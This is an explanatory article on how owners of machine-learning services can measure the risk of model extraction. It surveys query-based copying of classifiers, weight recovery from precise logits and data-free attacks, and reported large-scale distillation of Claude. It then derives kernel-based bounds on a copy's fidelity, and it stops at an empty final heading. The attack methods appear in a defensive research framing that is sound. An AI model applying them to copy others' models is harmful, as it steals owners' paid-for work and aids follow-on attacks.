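# Measuring model extraction risk before the attack is known: from theoretical bounds to scores a model owner can compute

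## What model extraction is and why an owner would measure the risk in advance

Model extraction is an attack on a machine learning model that its owner offers as a service. Without seeing inside the model, the attacker sends it inputs, collects its answers and trains a second model to answer in the same way. An owner who has paid for data, computing time and expert work therefore risks letting a customer make a working copy. A few researchers study whether the owner can measure that risk in advance, from the model itself, without knowing which attack will be used.

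The usual setting is a cloud platform with a prediction interface, where a customer submits an input such as an image and receives a classification, often for a fee per query. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, note that such an interface gives some protection by hiding the model's architecture and parameters. But an attacker needs only the same access as a customer. They gather inputs, such as unlabeled photographs, submit them, and train their own model on the results, treating the answers as correct labels. The owner's model is called the victim model and the copy is called the surrogate model, though some authors write "target" and "substitute" instead.

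The query budget is the number of queries the attacker may send to the victim model. It matters because each query may cost money and may make the owner more likely to notice the attack, as *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) explains. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, although attacks that work without any real images usually need millions.

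Services also differ in how much each answer reveals. A hard label is only the name of the most likely class, such as "cat". A full probability output, or soft label, gives a probability for every class, such as 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for fox, so the attacker also learns that the victim model assigns some probability to dog and much less to fox. Some interfaces return only the top few classes with their scores, and some expose the logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. Oliynyk and colleagues report that earlier experiments produced better surrogates from probabilities than from labels.

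An attacker can train a better model from the victim's answers than from the correct labels. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) attacked a classifier trained on a billion Instagram images. They trained a surrogate on the classifier's probabilities for about 130,000 pictures from ImageNet, a public image collection. The surrogate placed the right class among its five best guesses 84.81% of the time, compared with 83.50% for the same network trained on ImageNet's own labels.

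### What the attacker wants

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two motives for attackers, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants a cheap substitute to use or sell without paying for the original. An attacker engaged in reconnaissance builds a copy of the victim model to prepare a further attack. One such attack uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. These are much easier to construct when the attacker has the model's parameters, and many that fool a faithful copy will also fool the victim. Another is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, adds that someone with a copy can analyse it offline or retrain it for harmful purposes, beyond the reach of the original's access controls.

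Companies that sell language models have reported large-scale theft. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models, in order to train their own. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges, all between May and July, to operators linked to Alibaba. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, also in September. Laboratories also commonly and legitimately use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic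 objects to competitors using it in breach of the terms of service.

The danger depends on access as well as on the model. In October, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the data lost to distillation attacks by about 90% to 99% (The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). Most research on extraction, however, concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, so it is easy to count how often two models agree.

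### Accuracy and fidelity

A surrogate can be scored on accuracy, the share of inputs on which it gives the true label, or on fidelity, the share on which it gives the same label as the victim, right or wrong. According to Jagielski and Papernot, a thief wants accuracy, since reproducing the victim's mistakes brings no profit, whereas someone preparing a further attack wants fidelity, even to the mistakes.

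Suppose a victim sorts ten pictures into cats (C) and dogs (D) and gets four of them wrong. Two attackers make copies.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | | |
| Victim | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | C | C | 60% | |
| Copy A | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | 100% | 60% |
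| Copy B | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | C | C | 60% | 100% |

Copy A classifies more accurately than copy B but matches the victim less closely. A thief would prefer copy A, but an attacker who wanted to study the victim's weak points would choose copy B, which shares all four of them.

The example works only because its victim is poor, with an error rate of 40%. Accuracy and fidelity can differ only on inputs that the victim gets wrong, because a surrogate that agrees with a correct answer is also correct. The difference between the two scores therefore can't exceed the victim's error rate, so it is small when the victim is good. In one experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the victim classified 95.75% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and a surrogate scored 87.98% for accuracy and 88.79% for fidelity. The distinction matters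 more for weak victims, and for unusual inputs such as adversarial examples, which even a strong victim often gets wrong.

A fidelity figure is meaningful only for a stated distribution of inputs. Jagielski and colleagues call an extraction functionally equivalent if the surrogate matches the victim on every possible input, which is far harder than matching it on ordinary photographs. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that a surrogate's accuracy is uninformative unless the victim's is also known. An accuracy of 88% is a near-perfect result against a victim that scores 89%, but a mediocre one against a victim that scores 99%.

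### Estimating the risk by running attacks

An owner can attack their own model to find out how exposed it is. According to *MER-Inspector* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), evaluators currently run a range of well-known attacks and record the fidelity and accuracy of the resulting surrogates. This approach needs no theory and produces a real copy that can be scored, but Zhang and colleagues call it "neither cost-effective nor future-proof".

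One objection to trial attacks is that they take a lot of computation, because each one involves training a new model. For a network of nearly 40 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues needed 2,980 seconds to carry out the simplest possible attack and 269 seconds to compute their risk score, about an eleventh of the time. The difference would be larger for more elaborate attacks, which choose queries in rounds and retrain after each round. However, this comparison somewhat overstates the score's advantage, because the 269 seconds are for a version computed from 100 training samples, while their experiments use 400 by default, which takes longer.

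A company can easily spare fifty minutes of computing for one attack, but it would need to run more than one to measure the risk, because attackers differ in what they know. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish 24 combinations of knowledge about the victim's training data, architecture and outputs, and they regard results as comparable only within a combination. They found no published attack for a quarter of the combinations, so an owner who relied on the literature would have no attack to run for those.

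A more serious problem is that known attacks understate the risk from attacks not yet invented. In experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, the standard method, which trains only on the images the victim has labelled, produced a surrogate with 53.61% fidelity after 250 queries against the CIFAR-10 victim. With the same victim and number of queries, MixMatch, a training technique that also learns from unlabelled images, raised fidelity to 88.79%, more than the standard method achieved with 4,000 queries. An owner who had tested only the standard attack and capped each customer at 250 queries would have been wrong to feel safe.

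A trial attack gives a lower bound on the risk. If it reaches 88% fidelity, an attacker can copy the model at least that closely. But the owner learns little from a 54% result about what a better attacker could do.

### Ranking, prediction and guarantee

An attack-agnostic measure is a risk score that the owner computes from the victim model and its data, without choosing or running an attack. The owner can do this because it has the model's parameters and training set. Zhang and colleagues, who describe their work as the first of its kind, derive such a score, model recovery complexity, from a theoretical analysis of an attacker with every capability that earlier query-based attacks assumed. Because the score measures a property of the model itself, it is meant to stay informative as attacks improve. However, researchers must attack a collection of models to test whether a score tracks the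 risk, so the evidence for an attack-agnostic score is still limited to the attacks available at the time.

Such a measure could give an owner a ranking, a predicted fidelity or a guarantee, and these differ greatly in how useful they are. For example, a company might have two candidate models, A and B, and plan to release one of them.

A ranking shows the company that B is easier to extract than A. That is enough to choose between them, but both might be easy to copy, or neither. Zhang and colleagues' framework produces this kind of ranking. It takes two models and outputs a single bit indicating which is easier to extract, which was correct for up to 89.58% of the pairs they tested.

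A predicted fidelity is a number. For example, the company might predict that an attacker with 10,000 queries and access to probabilities will match B on about 85% of ordinary inputs. It could use that number to decide whether a defence is worthwhile. Predictions for both models would also rank them, but a ranking alone doesn't give the fidelity to expect for either model. The prediction has to come with a description of the attacker, and the company can test it by running that attack and measuring the error in percentage points.

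With a guarantee, the company would know that no attacker can exceed a stated fidelity within a stated query budget, whatever method they use. This requires a proof, because experiments cannot test methods that do not yet exist. Jagielski and colleagues give a theorem of this general kind. They construct small two-layer networks of width 3k that an attacker cannot copy exactly without on the order of p^k queries, where p is the number of values each input feature can take. For 8-bit pixels p is 256, so a network with k = 10 would require about 10^24 queries, far beyond any real budget.

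The same theorem shows how narrow a guarantee can be. These networks are hard to copy because they return zero everywhere except in a minute part of the input space. A surrogate that always returned zero would therefore have high fidelity on randomly chosen inputs, even though exact copying is infeasible. The proof also assumes that the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, but Jagielski and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered a network by measuring the power consumption of the chip that ran it.

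### Pearson and Kendall correlations

Researchers test a score by computing it for several models, attacking each model, and comparing the scores with the fidelities. They commonly summarise the comparison with two correlation coefficients, both of which range from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that fidelity tends to rise with the score, a value near −1 means that fidelity tends to fall as the score rises, and a value near 0 means that neither pattern holds.

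The Pearson correlation measures how close the points on a plot of fidelity against score lie to a straight line. For example, three models might have scores of 1, 2 and 3 and fidelities of 70%, 80% and 84%. The scores differ from their mean by −1, 0 and 1, and the fidelities differ from theirs by −8, 2 and 6 percentage points. Multiplying each model's two deviations and adding the products gives 14. The squared deviations sum to 2 for the scores and 104 for the fidelities. Dividing 14 by the square root of 2 × 104 gives a correlation of about 0.97, so the points lie close to a straight line.

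The Kendall correlation depends only on the order of values, not on the distances between them. Take four models with scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 and fidelities of 70%, 80%, 78% and 90%. In five of the six possible pairs, the model with the higher score also has the higher fidelity. The order is reversed in the pair with fidelities of 80% and 78%. Kendall's coefficient is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which here gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. It is the natural test of a ranking because it translates directly into the share of pairs that the score puts in the right order, here five in six.

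Low model recovery complexity is supposed to mean high risk, so a Kendall coefficient near −1 would support the measure. In small groups, however, that value can easily arise by chance. A group of three models has only three pairs, so without ties the coefficient can take only four values, and a score unrelated to risk would produce exactly −1 one time in six. Two of the four architecture families that Zhang and colleagues tested have three members each.

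Neither coefficient measures the overall level of risk. Subtracting 30 points from every fidelity in the Pearson example leaves the correlation at 0.97, even though agreement between the most exposed model and its copy falls from 84% of inputs to 54%. A correlation that strong gives an owner reason to trust how the score ranks similar models, but the owner would need results from actual attacks on some of them to convert a score into a fidelity percentage.

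## Choosing the attacker and the quantity to measure

An owner measuring extraction risk has to decide which attacker to measure against and how to score the copy. An image classifier that is fairly safe from a customer with no suitable photographs may be badly exposed to a competitor who has thousands.

### Risk as the best copy an attack can produce

Zhang and colleagues define the extraction risk of a victim model as the highest fidelity that a given attack can reach. In symbols:

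Risk(f_v) = max F(f_s, f_v), over all surrogates f_s that the attack A(C, S) can produce

Here f_v is the victim, f_s is a surrogate and F is the fidelity between them on inputs from a stated distribution. C is the attacker's capabilities, such as the data they hold, what they know about the victim and how many queries they may send. S is the attacker's strategy, meaning their rule for choosing queries.

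The definition uses a maximum because training involves chance, so one attack can produce many different surrogates, and the owner has to worry about the best of them. If three runs of an attack give fidelities of 81%, 83% and 82%, the owner should record 83%, though a fourth run might do better. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues train each surrogate for 100 passes through the data and record the highest fidelity it reaches on the test images at any point. A real attacker could pick the best version of the surrogate in much the same way, by comparing it with the victim on spare images.

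Because C and S appear in the formula, a victim has no single extraction risk until somebody fills them in.

### The worst-case attacker

Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker with the combined capabilities assumed in earlier attacks. The attacker has every input in the victim's training set, but not the correct labels, and knows the victim's architecture and initialisation (its parameter values before training). The attacker can send unlimited queries and receives the full probability output for each one.

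This choice makes sense because an attacker can always ignore a capability, so adding one never lowers the most it can achieve. A model that resists this attacker should also resist any attacker with only some of the same advantages.

These advantages are not equally valuable, and full probabilities help a lot. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, sent 5,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier and obtained a surrogate with 88.8% accuracy from probabilities, against 81.5% from labels alone. Knowing the initialisation seems to help very little. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, surrogates matched the victim on 93.7% of test images when they shared its initialisation and saw the training examples in the same order, and on 93.4% when they shared neither. Zhang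 and colleagues assume a shared initialisation mainly to simplify the mathematics by treating the attack as a kernel problem.

In the same experiment, small random differences introduced by graphics processors kept fidelity below 94% when everything else was the same. This is why even a very well-informed attacker falls short of a perfect copy.

Access to the training inputs is the assumption an owner is most likely to find far-fetched. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) defends a slightly weaker assumption, that the attacker knows roughly what the training data looked like and has a large unlabelled collection of similar material. It describes this as the most capable plausible attacker. It also points out that such an attacker defeats any defence that looks for unusual queries, because the attacker's queries look like everyone else's and the detector does no better than chance.

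### Why query strategy drops out

Much of the research on extraction is about how to choose queries. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and an attacker with a budget of 5,000 queries has to decide which tenth to send. They might choose the images their current surrogate is least certain about, or images that differ from one another as much as possible. Each rule gives a different surrogate, so an owner who wanted to measure the risk would have to try them all.

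With no limit on queries, the attacker sends all 50,000. Every selection rule then ends with the same set of images and answers, so the risk no longer depends on S, only on C. This makes an attack-agnostic analysis possible, because the owner can study one fixed training problem in which a surrogate learns to reproduce the victim's outputs on the victim's own training set.

However, the argument shows only that strategy is irrelevant to an attacker who sends nothing but training inputs, and an attacker with unlimited queries could also make up inputs. Citing earlier attacks, Zhang and colleagues say that querying the whole training set gives "nearly maximum fidelity". That is an empirical claim about attacks that train a copy by imitation, and other kinds of attack exist.

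### What this attacker cannot do

Jagielski and colleagues built an attack that recovers a network's weights without training a surrogate. It works on networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises linearly. The network's output along any straight line through the input space is made of straight segments that meet at a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. The attacker searches for these kinks and compares the slopes on either side of each, which reveals the weights leading into that unit, except for their sign. The attacker then works out the signs and solves for the last layer with ordinary algebra.

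This attack's queries lie along random lines and needn't resemble photographs, so an analysis restricted to training images misses it. But the attack needs raw logits with 64-bit precision, which few owners have any reason to expose. Zhang and colleagues' definition covers only what an attacker can learn from queries, so their attacker also has no side channels, such as measurements of a chip's power use.

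The experiments also omit attackers who use a different architecture from the victim's, and this more ordinary omission may matter more. Using the victim's architecture can be a handicap if that architecture is hard to train. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, LeViT-384, a transformer-based image classifier, scored 84.00% for accuracy, and its surrogate, another LeViT-384, reached a fidelity of only 72.55%. They also trained a DenseNet201, a different type of network, which scored 94.85% for accuracy. The DenseNet and the LeViT victim must both be right, and therefore agree, on at least 78.85% of the test images (94.85 + 84.00 − 100). So the DenseNet, which never queried the LeViT model, matches it more often than the supposed worst-case copy does.

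The DenseNet learned from correct labels, which Zhang and colleagues' attacker doesn't have. But a competitor with labelled data would be in the same position, and so might one with more images or a larger model than the owner's. "Worst case" here means the worst within one family of attacks, and an owner can find out how strong that family is only by running attacks.

### The case that risk depends on the attacker's data

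In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) dispute a more basic assumption, common in papers on extraction, that an attacker saves the cost of both collecting and labelling data. They argue that the attacker often saves neither, because current attacks implicitly rely on in-distribution data, meaning inputs from the same source as the victim's training data. Someone who already has such data has done much of the work of building a model, and the victim only supplies labels.

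If this is right, extraction risk depends on the attacker as well as the model. To test this, Shafran and colleagues describe an attacker by their in-distribution data, their other data and their policy for choosing queries, and compare how much each factor contributes. Access to in-distribution data mattered most, well ahead of the query policy, and the size of the victim model made no difference.

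They also attacked victims altered to answer differently on inputs unlike their training data. Queries with unrelated images then reveal little about the model's normal behaviour, while in-distribution queries still get the normal answers. The alteration makes the victim somewhat less accurate, so it has a drawback as a defence, but it makes the objection concrete. If two victims agree on all ordinary photographs and only one has been altered in this way, Zhang and colleagues' attacker would find them equally easy to copy, because it sends only training images. An attacker with only unrelated images would find the altered one harder to copy.

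*Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) found that ordinary attacks succeed only when the queries come from a distribution close to the victim's training data. However, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* reports attacks that recovered meaningful behaviour despite restricted queries and a significant mismatch with the training data.

In Shi and colleagues' experiments, knowing the class names and having an easy source of pictures of them raised the surrogate's accuracy far more than the victim's first 5,000 answers did. They asked Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, for "a photo of a" followed by each class name, and collected 200,000 pictures. They trained a surrogate on these pictures, and it scored 80.6% on CIFAR-10 before they had queried the victim. Adding 5,000 labels from the victim raised the score to 81.5%, and 200,000 labels raised it to 87.86%, compared with about 93.9%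 for the victim itself. Without the preliminary training on generated pictures, the surrogate scored only 47.9% with 5,000 queries.

This result only partly supports Shafran and colleagues. It confirms that an attack's success depends mostly on the attacker's data, but it also suggests that good data is no longer hard to get, at least for everyday subjects such as cats and lorries. An owner whose model reads unusual medical scans can probably still rely on suitable data being scarce, because a public generator is less likely to produce convincing examples.

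The disagreement with Zhang and colleagues is narrower than it first appears. They hold the attacker fixed and vary the victim, and they find that fidelity differs widely, from 71.82% to 89.69% across 16 architectures on CIFAR-10. They also agree that model size explains little, with a Pearson correlation of only −0.28 between parameter count and fidelity. Both the model and the attacker's data affect the outcome, so an owner needs to know whether a ranking of models made for one attacker still holds for another.

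Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that it does. They changed the attacker but not their comparison method, which ranked 90.42% of pairs correctly when the attacker queried CIFAR-10 victims with images from CIFAR-100, 92.08% when the attacker saw only labels, and 91.25% with a limit of 20,000 queries. These figures are as good as those for the worst-case attacker. But CIFAR-100 is a closely related collection of small colour photographs, so the test doesn't cover an attacker with truly unsuitable data. On present evidence, an owner can hope to rank models without knowing the attacker in detail, but needs to know what data the attacker has to predict how faithful a copy will be.

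### What a copy costs

Shafran and colleagues also calculate when an attack on a CIFAR-10 model saves the attacker money. The victim model's answers must cost less than the expense they replace, which is calculated to be $2,400. Dividing $2,400 by the number of queries gives the break-even price per label.

The attack in *Data-Free Model Extraction* uses no real images. It trains a generator to produce inputs on which the victim and the surrogate disagree, and it needs about 20 million queries, so it breaks even at $2,400 / 20,000,000, or $0.00012 per query. An attacker with 3,000 in-distribution images needs only 3,000 queries and breaks even at $2,400 / 3,000, or $0.80 per query. If the owner charges $0.001 per query, the attacker without data would pay $20,000 to avoid spending $2,400, while the attacker with data would pay $3.

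(The paper's text gives the outlay as $2,000, citing Google Cloud, although the calculation uses $2,400. The lower figure would reduce both thresholds by a sixth, which changes nothing important.)

Attacks without data now need fewer queries. *CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024) needed 6.32 million label-only queries on CIFAR-10 to match the best earlier method. That raises the break-even price to about $0.00038 per answer, so the attack would still lose money at $0.001 per answer.

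The calculation has two weaknesses. It leaves out what the attacker spent on finding the 3,000 images, which by Shafran and colleagues' own argument may be the larger cost. It also relies on CIFAR-10 models, which are cheap to replace. If a victim model would cost $1 million to replace, an attack with 20 million queries would save money at any price below five cents a label, assuming that many queries were enough to copy it.

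Attacks on more expensive models do appear to save a lot. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes copying commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The largest copies required about $198 of rented computing, and the answers from OpenAI's model cost about $88. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) reports a victim model that took 56 GPU hours to train and a copy that took about five minutes. Neither comparison includes the cost of collecting inputs, so both are consistent with the view that extraction is cheap for people who already have suitable data. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) agrees that researchers have exaggerated the savings, partly because sophisticated attacks require more expertise than training a model from scratch. However, it also presents a simpler attack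 with low computing costs and concludes that the threat is still substantial.

### Matching the measurement to the worry

Cost matters much less to someone who wants the copy for a further attack than to a thief. Shafran and colleagues exclude high-fidelity attacks from their argument, so the $0.00012 figure gives an owner no reason to worry less about follow-on attacks.

Such an owner should also be wary of relying on fidelity on ordinary images. In Jagielski and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST experiment, the surrogates that matched the victim on 93.4% of test images matched it on only 67.1% of adversarial examples. When Shi and colleagues trained a surrogate on generated pictures, its accuracy kept improving, but the share of its adversarial examples that also fooled the victim peaked within the first five passes and then declined. That share, often called the transfer rate, is the direct measure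 of how useful a surrogate is for this attack.

To compare release candidates fairly, an owner needs to use the same attacker for every candidate. Zhang and colleagues' worst-case attacker is convenient because it removes the choice of query strategy. The LeViT example suggests that if the attacker always uses a surrogate with the candidate's own architecture, a candidate may look safe only because that architecture trains badly. The owner should therefore also test all the candidates against a surrogate with one strong architecture.

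| The owner's concern | Quantity to measure | Attacker to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | The surrogate's accuracy compared with the victim's, and the total cost of reaching it, including data | A competitor with the data they could realistically collect or generate, the outputs that the service returns, and a limited budget |
| Follow-on attacks | The transfer rate of adversarial examples, or fidelity on altered inputs | Someone with in-distribution data and many queries who doesn't need to save money; direct recovery of weights as well, if the service exposes precise logits |
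| Comparing release candidates | The order of the candidates by fidelity on ordinary inputs | Zhang and colleagues' worst-case attacker, the same for every candidate, with a check using one strong surrogate architecture |

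## Deriving the bounds on fidelity and generalisation

The worst-case attacker sends the victim model its own training inputs and trains a copy on the answers. The copy will usually match the victim well on those inputs because it was trained to. The owner needs to know how often the two models will disagree on new inputs, a rate called the fidelity gap (one minus the fidelity). Zhang and colleagues derive an upper bound on this gap.

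Much of the mathematics comes from research on distillation, in which a "student" model is trained on the outputs of a developer's original model, the "teacher". *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation* (Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues, 2023) proves bounds on how often a student errs. The same argument applies to extraction, where the victim is the teacher and the surrogate is the student.

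### A straight-line approximation to the network

A network's outputs are a complicated function of its parameters, but a smooth function is nearly a straight line close to any starting point. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and its output is θ². At θ = 3 the output is 9 and the slope is 6, so the straight-line estimate for θ = 3.1 is 9 + 6 × 0.1 = 9.6. The true value is 9.61. At θ = 4 the estimate is 15 and the true value is 16, so the approximation gets worse with distance from θ = 3.

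For a network that starts training with parameters θ_0 and finishes with parameters θ, the same approximation is:

f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ0(x) + (θ − θ_0)^T ∇f_θ0(x)

The gradient ∇f_θ0(x) lists how strongly the output on input x responds to a small change in each parameter. The first part of the formula is the untrained network's output, and the rest is the change that training produces. The formula is linear in the parameters but can be a complicated function of x.

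This approximation works best for wide networks, which have many units in each layer. With so many parameters, each needs to change only slightly to produce a given change in output, so the parameters stay close to their initial values. The approximation becomes exact in the limit of infinite width. Zhang and colleagues assume that both victim and surrogate are wide and have more parameters than they need to fit the training data.

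The gradients also define the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures the similarity between inputs. Its value k(x, x') is the inner product of the gradients at x and x'. If this value is large and positive, a training step that raises the output on x also raises the output on x'.

Suppose a network has two parameters and one output, and its gradients at two training inputs are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The inner product of each gradient with itself is 1, and their inner product with each other is 0.8. The NTK matrix, Θ, collects these values:

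| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Input 2 | 0.8 | 1 |

A classifier with K classes has K outputs, so each pair of inputs contributes a K × K block, and the matrix for N training inputs has NK rows and NK columns. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and ten classes, the matrix has 250 billion entries.

### Extraction as a kernel problem

The worst-case attacker starts from the victim's own initial parameters, so the untrained output f_θ0(x) is the same for both models and the attacker only has to reproduce the victim's change in output during training. Write Δ_v for the victim's change and Δ_s for the surrogate's. The attacker chooses Δ_s to minimise:

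(1/N) Σ loss(Δ_s(x_i), Δ_v(x_i)) + (λ/2) ‖Δ_s‖²

The sum penalises mismatches on the N training inputs. The other term penalises the size of Δ_s, measured by its norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the set of functions that the kernel can build. For a linearised network, this norm is the length of the shortest parameter change that produces Δ_s. The number λ sets the weight of the norm penalty.

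A real attacker does not need to add this penalty. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that if a linearised network is trained on squared error until it fits perfectly, ordinary training finds the smallest parameter change that achieves the fit. The penalised problem has the same solution when λ is very small.

The representer theorem, a standard result about kernels, gives the form of the solution:

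Δ_s(x) = Σ α_i k(x, x_i)

Any parameter change is the sum of a part that lies along the training gradients and a part at right angles to all of them. The part at right angles adds length without affecting the training outputs, so the best solution doesn't contain any. The surrogate's change on any input is therefore a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training inputs, and the attacker's problem has NK unknown weights, however many parameters the network has.

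To reproduce the victim exactly on the training inputs, the weights must satisfy Θα = Δ_v, which gives α = Θ^-1 Δ_v if Θ has an inverse. The squared norm of this exact copy is α^T Θ α, or:

Q = Δ_v^T Θ^-1 Δ_v

Harutyunyan and colleagues call a quantity of this kind the supervision complexity. They write it as Y^T K^-1 Y, where Y contains the targets that the student must fit and K is the kernel matrix rather than the number of classes. (Zhang and colleagues later turn Q into their risk score, model recovery complexity.)

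Q depends on both the size of the targets and how well they fit the kernel. In the two-input example, if training raised the victim's output by 1 on both inputs, the required parameter change is (1, 1/3), and Q is its squared length, 1.11. If training instead raised one output by 1 and lowered the other by 1, the required change is (1, −3) and Q is 10. Q is larger in the second case because the two inputs are similar under the kernel, so moving their outputs in opposite directions takes a larger parameter change than moving them together.

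Q also limits the size of the attacker's best solution. The exact copy has zero loss, so its total penalty is λQ/2. The best solution's total penalty is no higher, and its loss cannot be negative, so its squared norm is at most Q and its norm at most √Q. This step requires the loss to be zero for a perfect match and never negative, as squared error is.

### From training inputs to new inputs

A set of functions flexible enough to fit anything will contain one that fits the training data, whether or not that function works on other inputs. Rademacher complexity measures this flexibility. A coin toss gives each training input a sign, +1 or −1, and each function in the set is scored by multiplying its outputs by these signs and taking the average. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of the highest score in the set over all possible coin tosses. A set containing a single function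 has a complexity of 0, because the signs cancel out on average. A set that can produce every pattern of +1s and −1s on the training inputs, with no output larger than 1 in magnitude, has a complexity of 1.

For the functions whose norm is at most M, the Rademacher complexity is at most:

(M/N) √Tr(Θ)

The trace, Tr(Θ), is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The function that best fits a pattern of signs points in the direction of the signed sum of the training gradients, and its average is M/N times the length of that sum. Over many coin tosses the products of different gradients cancel, so the expected squared length is Tr(Θ), and the expected length is at most √Tr(Θ).

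In the two-input example, the signed sum has length 1.90 when the signs agree and 0.63 when they differ, for an average of 1.26. Dividing by N = 2 gives a true complexity of 0.63M, compared with 0.71M from the formula, so this step loosens the bound only slightly. The bound loosens more with several classes, because the proof replaces the worst of the K outputs with the sum over all of them.

The proof relates flexibility to disagreement through the surrogate's margin, which is its score for the victim's label minus its highest score for any other label. If the victim labels an input "cat" and the surrogate scores cat 5.0, dog 3.2 and fox 1.1, the margin is 1.8. The models agree when the margin is positive. A 2015 theorem by Kuznetsov, Mohri and Syed uses the margins on the training inputs and the Rademacher complexity to bound the rate of non-positive margins on new inputs.

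That theorem requires a value of M fixed in advance, but √Q depends on the training data. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to every whole-number value of M from 1 to a limit M_0, dividing the permitted chance of failure, δ, equally among them. They can then round √Q up to the next whole number, which is less than √Q + 1. They set M_0 so that any larger value would push the bound above 1. This works if the kernel's diagonal entries are of similar size.

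The last step is to add back the output of the untrained network. This shifts every function in the set by the same fixed amount, which leaves the set's Rademacher complexity unchanged.

### The fidelity gap bound

For a surrogate that solves the attacker's problem, this argument gives the following bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of training inputs:

fidelity gap ≤ (share of training inputs with margin ≤ γ) + 4K(√Q + 1)√Tr(Θ) / (γN) + 3√(log(2M_0/δ) / (2N))

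The margin term is the share of training inputs on which the surrogate either disagrees with the victim or agrees with a margin of at most γ, a positive number fixed in advance. In the cat example, the labels agree with a margin of 1.8, which counts as a failure if γ is 2 but not if γ is 1. If the surrogate exactly fits the victim's outputs on the training inputs, its margins on those inputs equal the victim's, so an owner could compute this term without training a surrogate.

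The complexity term accounts for the possibility that the surrogate matches the victim on the training inputs without having learned a rule that extends to others. It grows with Q and shrinks with N. However, Harutyunyan and colleagues show that more data does not always help. If the kernel is zero between different inputs, the ratio √(Q Tr(Θ))/N never falls below the average absolute size of the targets, however large N becomes, because nothing the surrogate learns about one input carries over to another. Random targets have a similar effect, because there is no pattern to carry over.

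The confidence term accounts for the chance that the training set is unrepresentative. With 50,000 inputs, M_0 = 1 and δ = 5%, it adds only 1.8 percentage points.

Doubling the margin parameter γ halves one of the two larger terms, the complexity term, but raises the other because more training inputs then fail the margin test. The bound is low only if γ is large compared with √Q and most training margins still exceed γ.

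### Putting numbers into the bound

Some assumed values show how loose the bound can be. They are for illustration and do not come from a real network. Let K = 10 and N = 50,000, as in CIFAR-10, and let the norm √Q be 10 and γ be 1. Let every diagonal entry of the kernel matrix be 100, which is then also κ, the largest value that such an entry can take. The trace is 50,000 × 10 × 100, or 50 million, and its square root is about 7,071. Leaving out the "+1", the complexity term is:

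4 × 10 × 10 × 7,071 / (1 × 50,000) ≈ 57

The fidelity gap is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 57 contains no information. The gaps that Zhang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 ranged from 10% to 28%.

Reducing the term to 1 would take about 160 million training inputs if the norm stayed at 10. Setting γ to 57 would also reduce it to 1, but the surrogate would then have to score the victim's label more than 57 points above every other label on most training inputs. The remaining option is to reduce the norm below about 0.18. Zhang and colleagues regard the bound as impractical for owners to compute because it requires too much computation, assumes an unrealistic attacker and depends on a careful choice of γ.

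Experiments by Harutyunyan and colleagues give some support to the idea behind the complexity term. On CIFAR-100, a small network, LeNet-5x8, reached 50.1% accuracy when it learned from a larger network's ordinary probabilities and 59.9% when it learned from softened ones. The developer softens the probabilities by dividing the larger network's logits by a constant, here 4, before converting them to probabilities, which makes the probabilities more even. Softening lowers the supervision complexity, even after allowing for the smaller size of the targets. An attacker who receives full probabilities can soften them too, so the difficulty of the attacker's task does not depend only on the victim.

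The theory uses the kernel of an untrained network, and another of their experiments casts doubt on that choice. They measured the complexity of several sets of targets for LeNet-5x8 on a two-class version of CIFAR-100. At the start of training, the correct labels and a trained teacher's predictions were about as complex as random labels, so the initial kernel did not distinguish a learnable task from an unlearnable one. The correct labels and the teacher's predictions became less complex early in training, as the network's kernel changed. The kernel of an infinitely wide network would not change.

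### The missing square root

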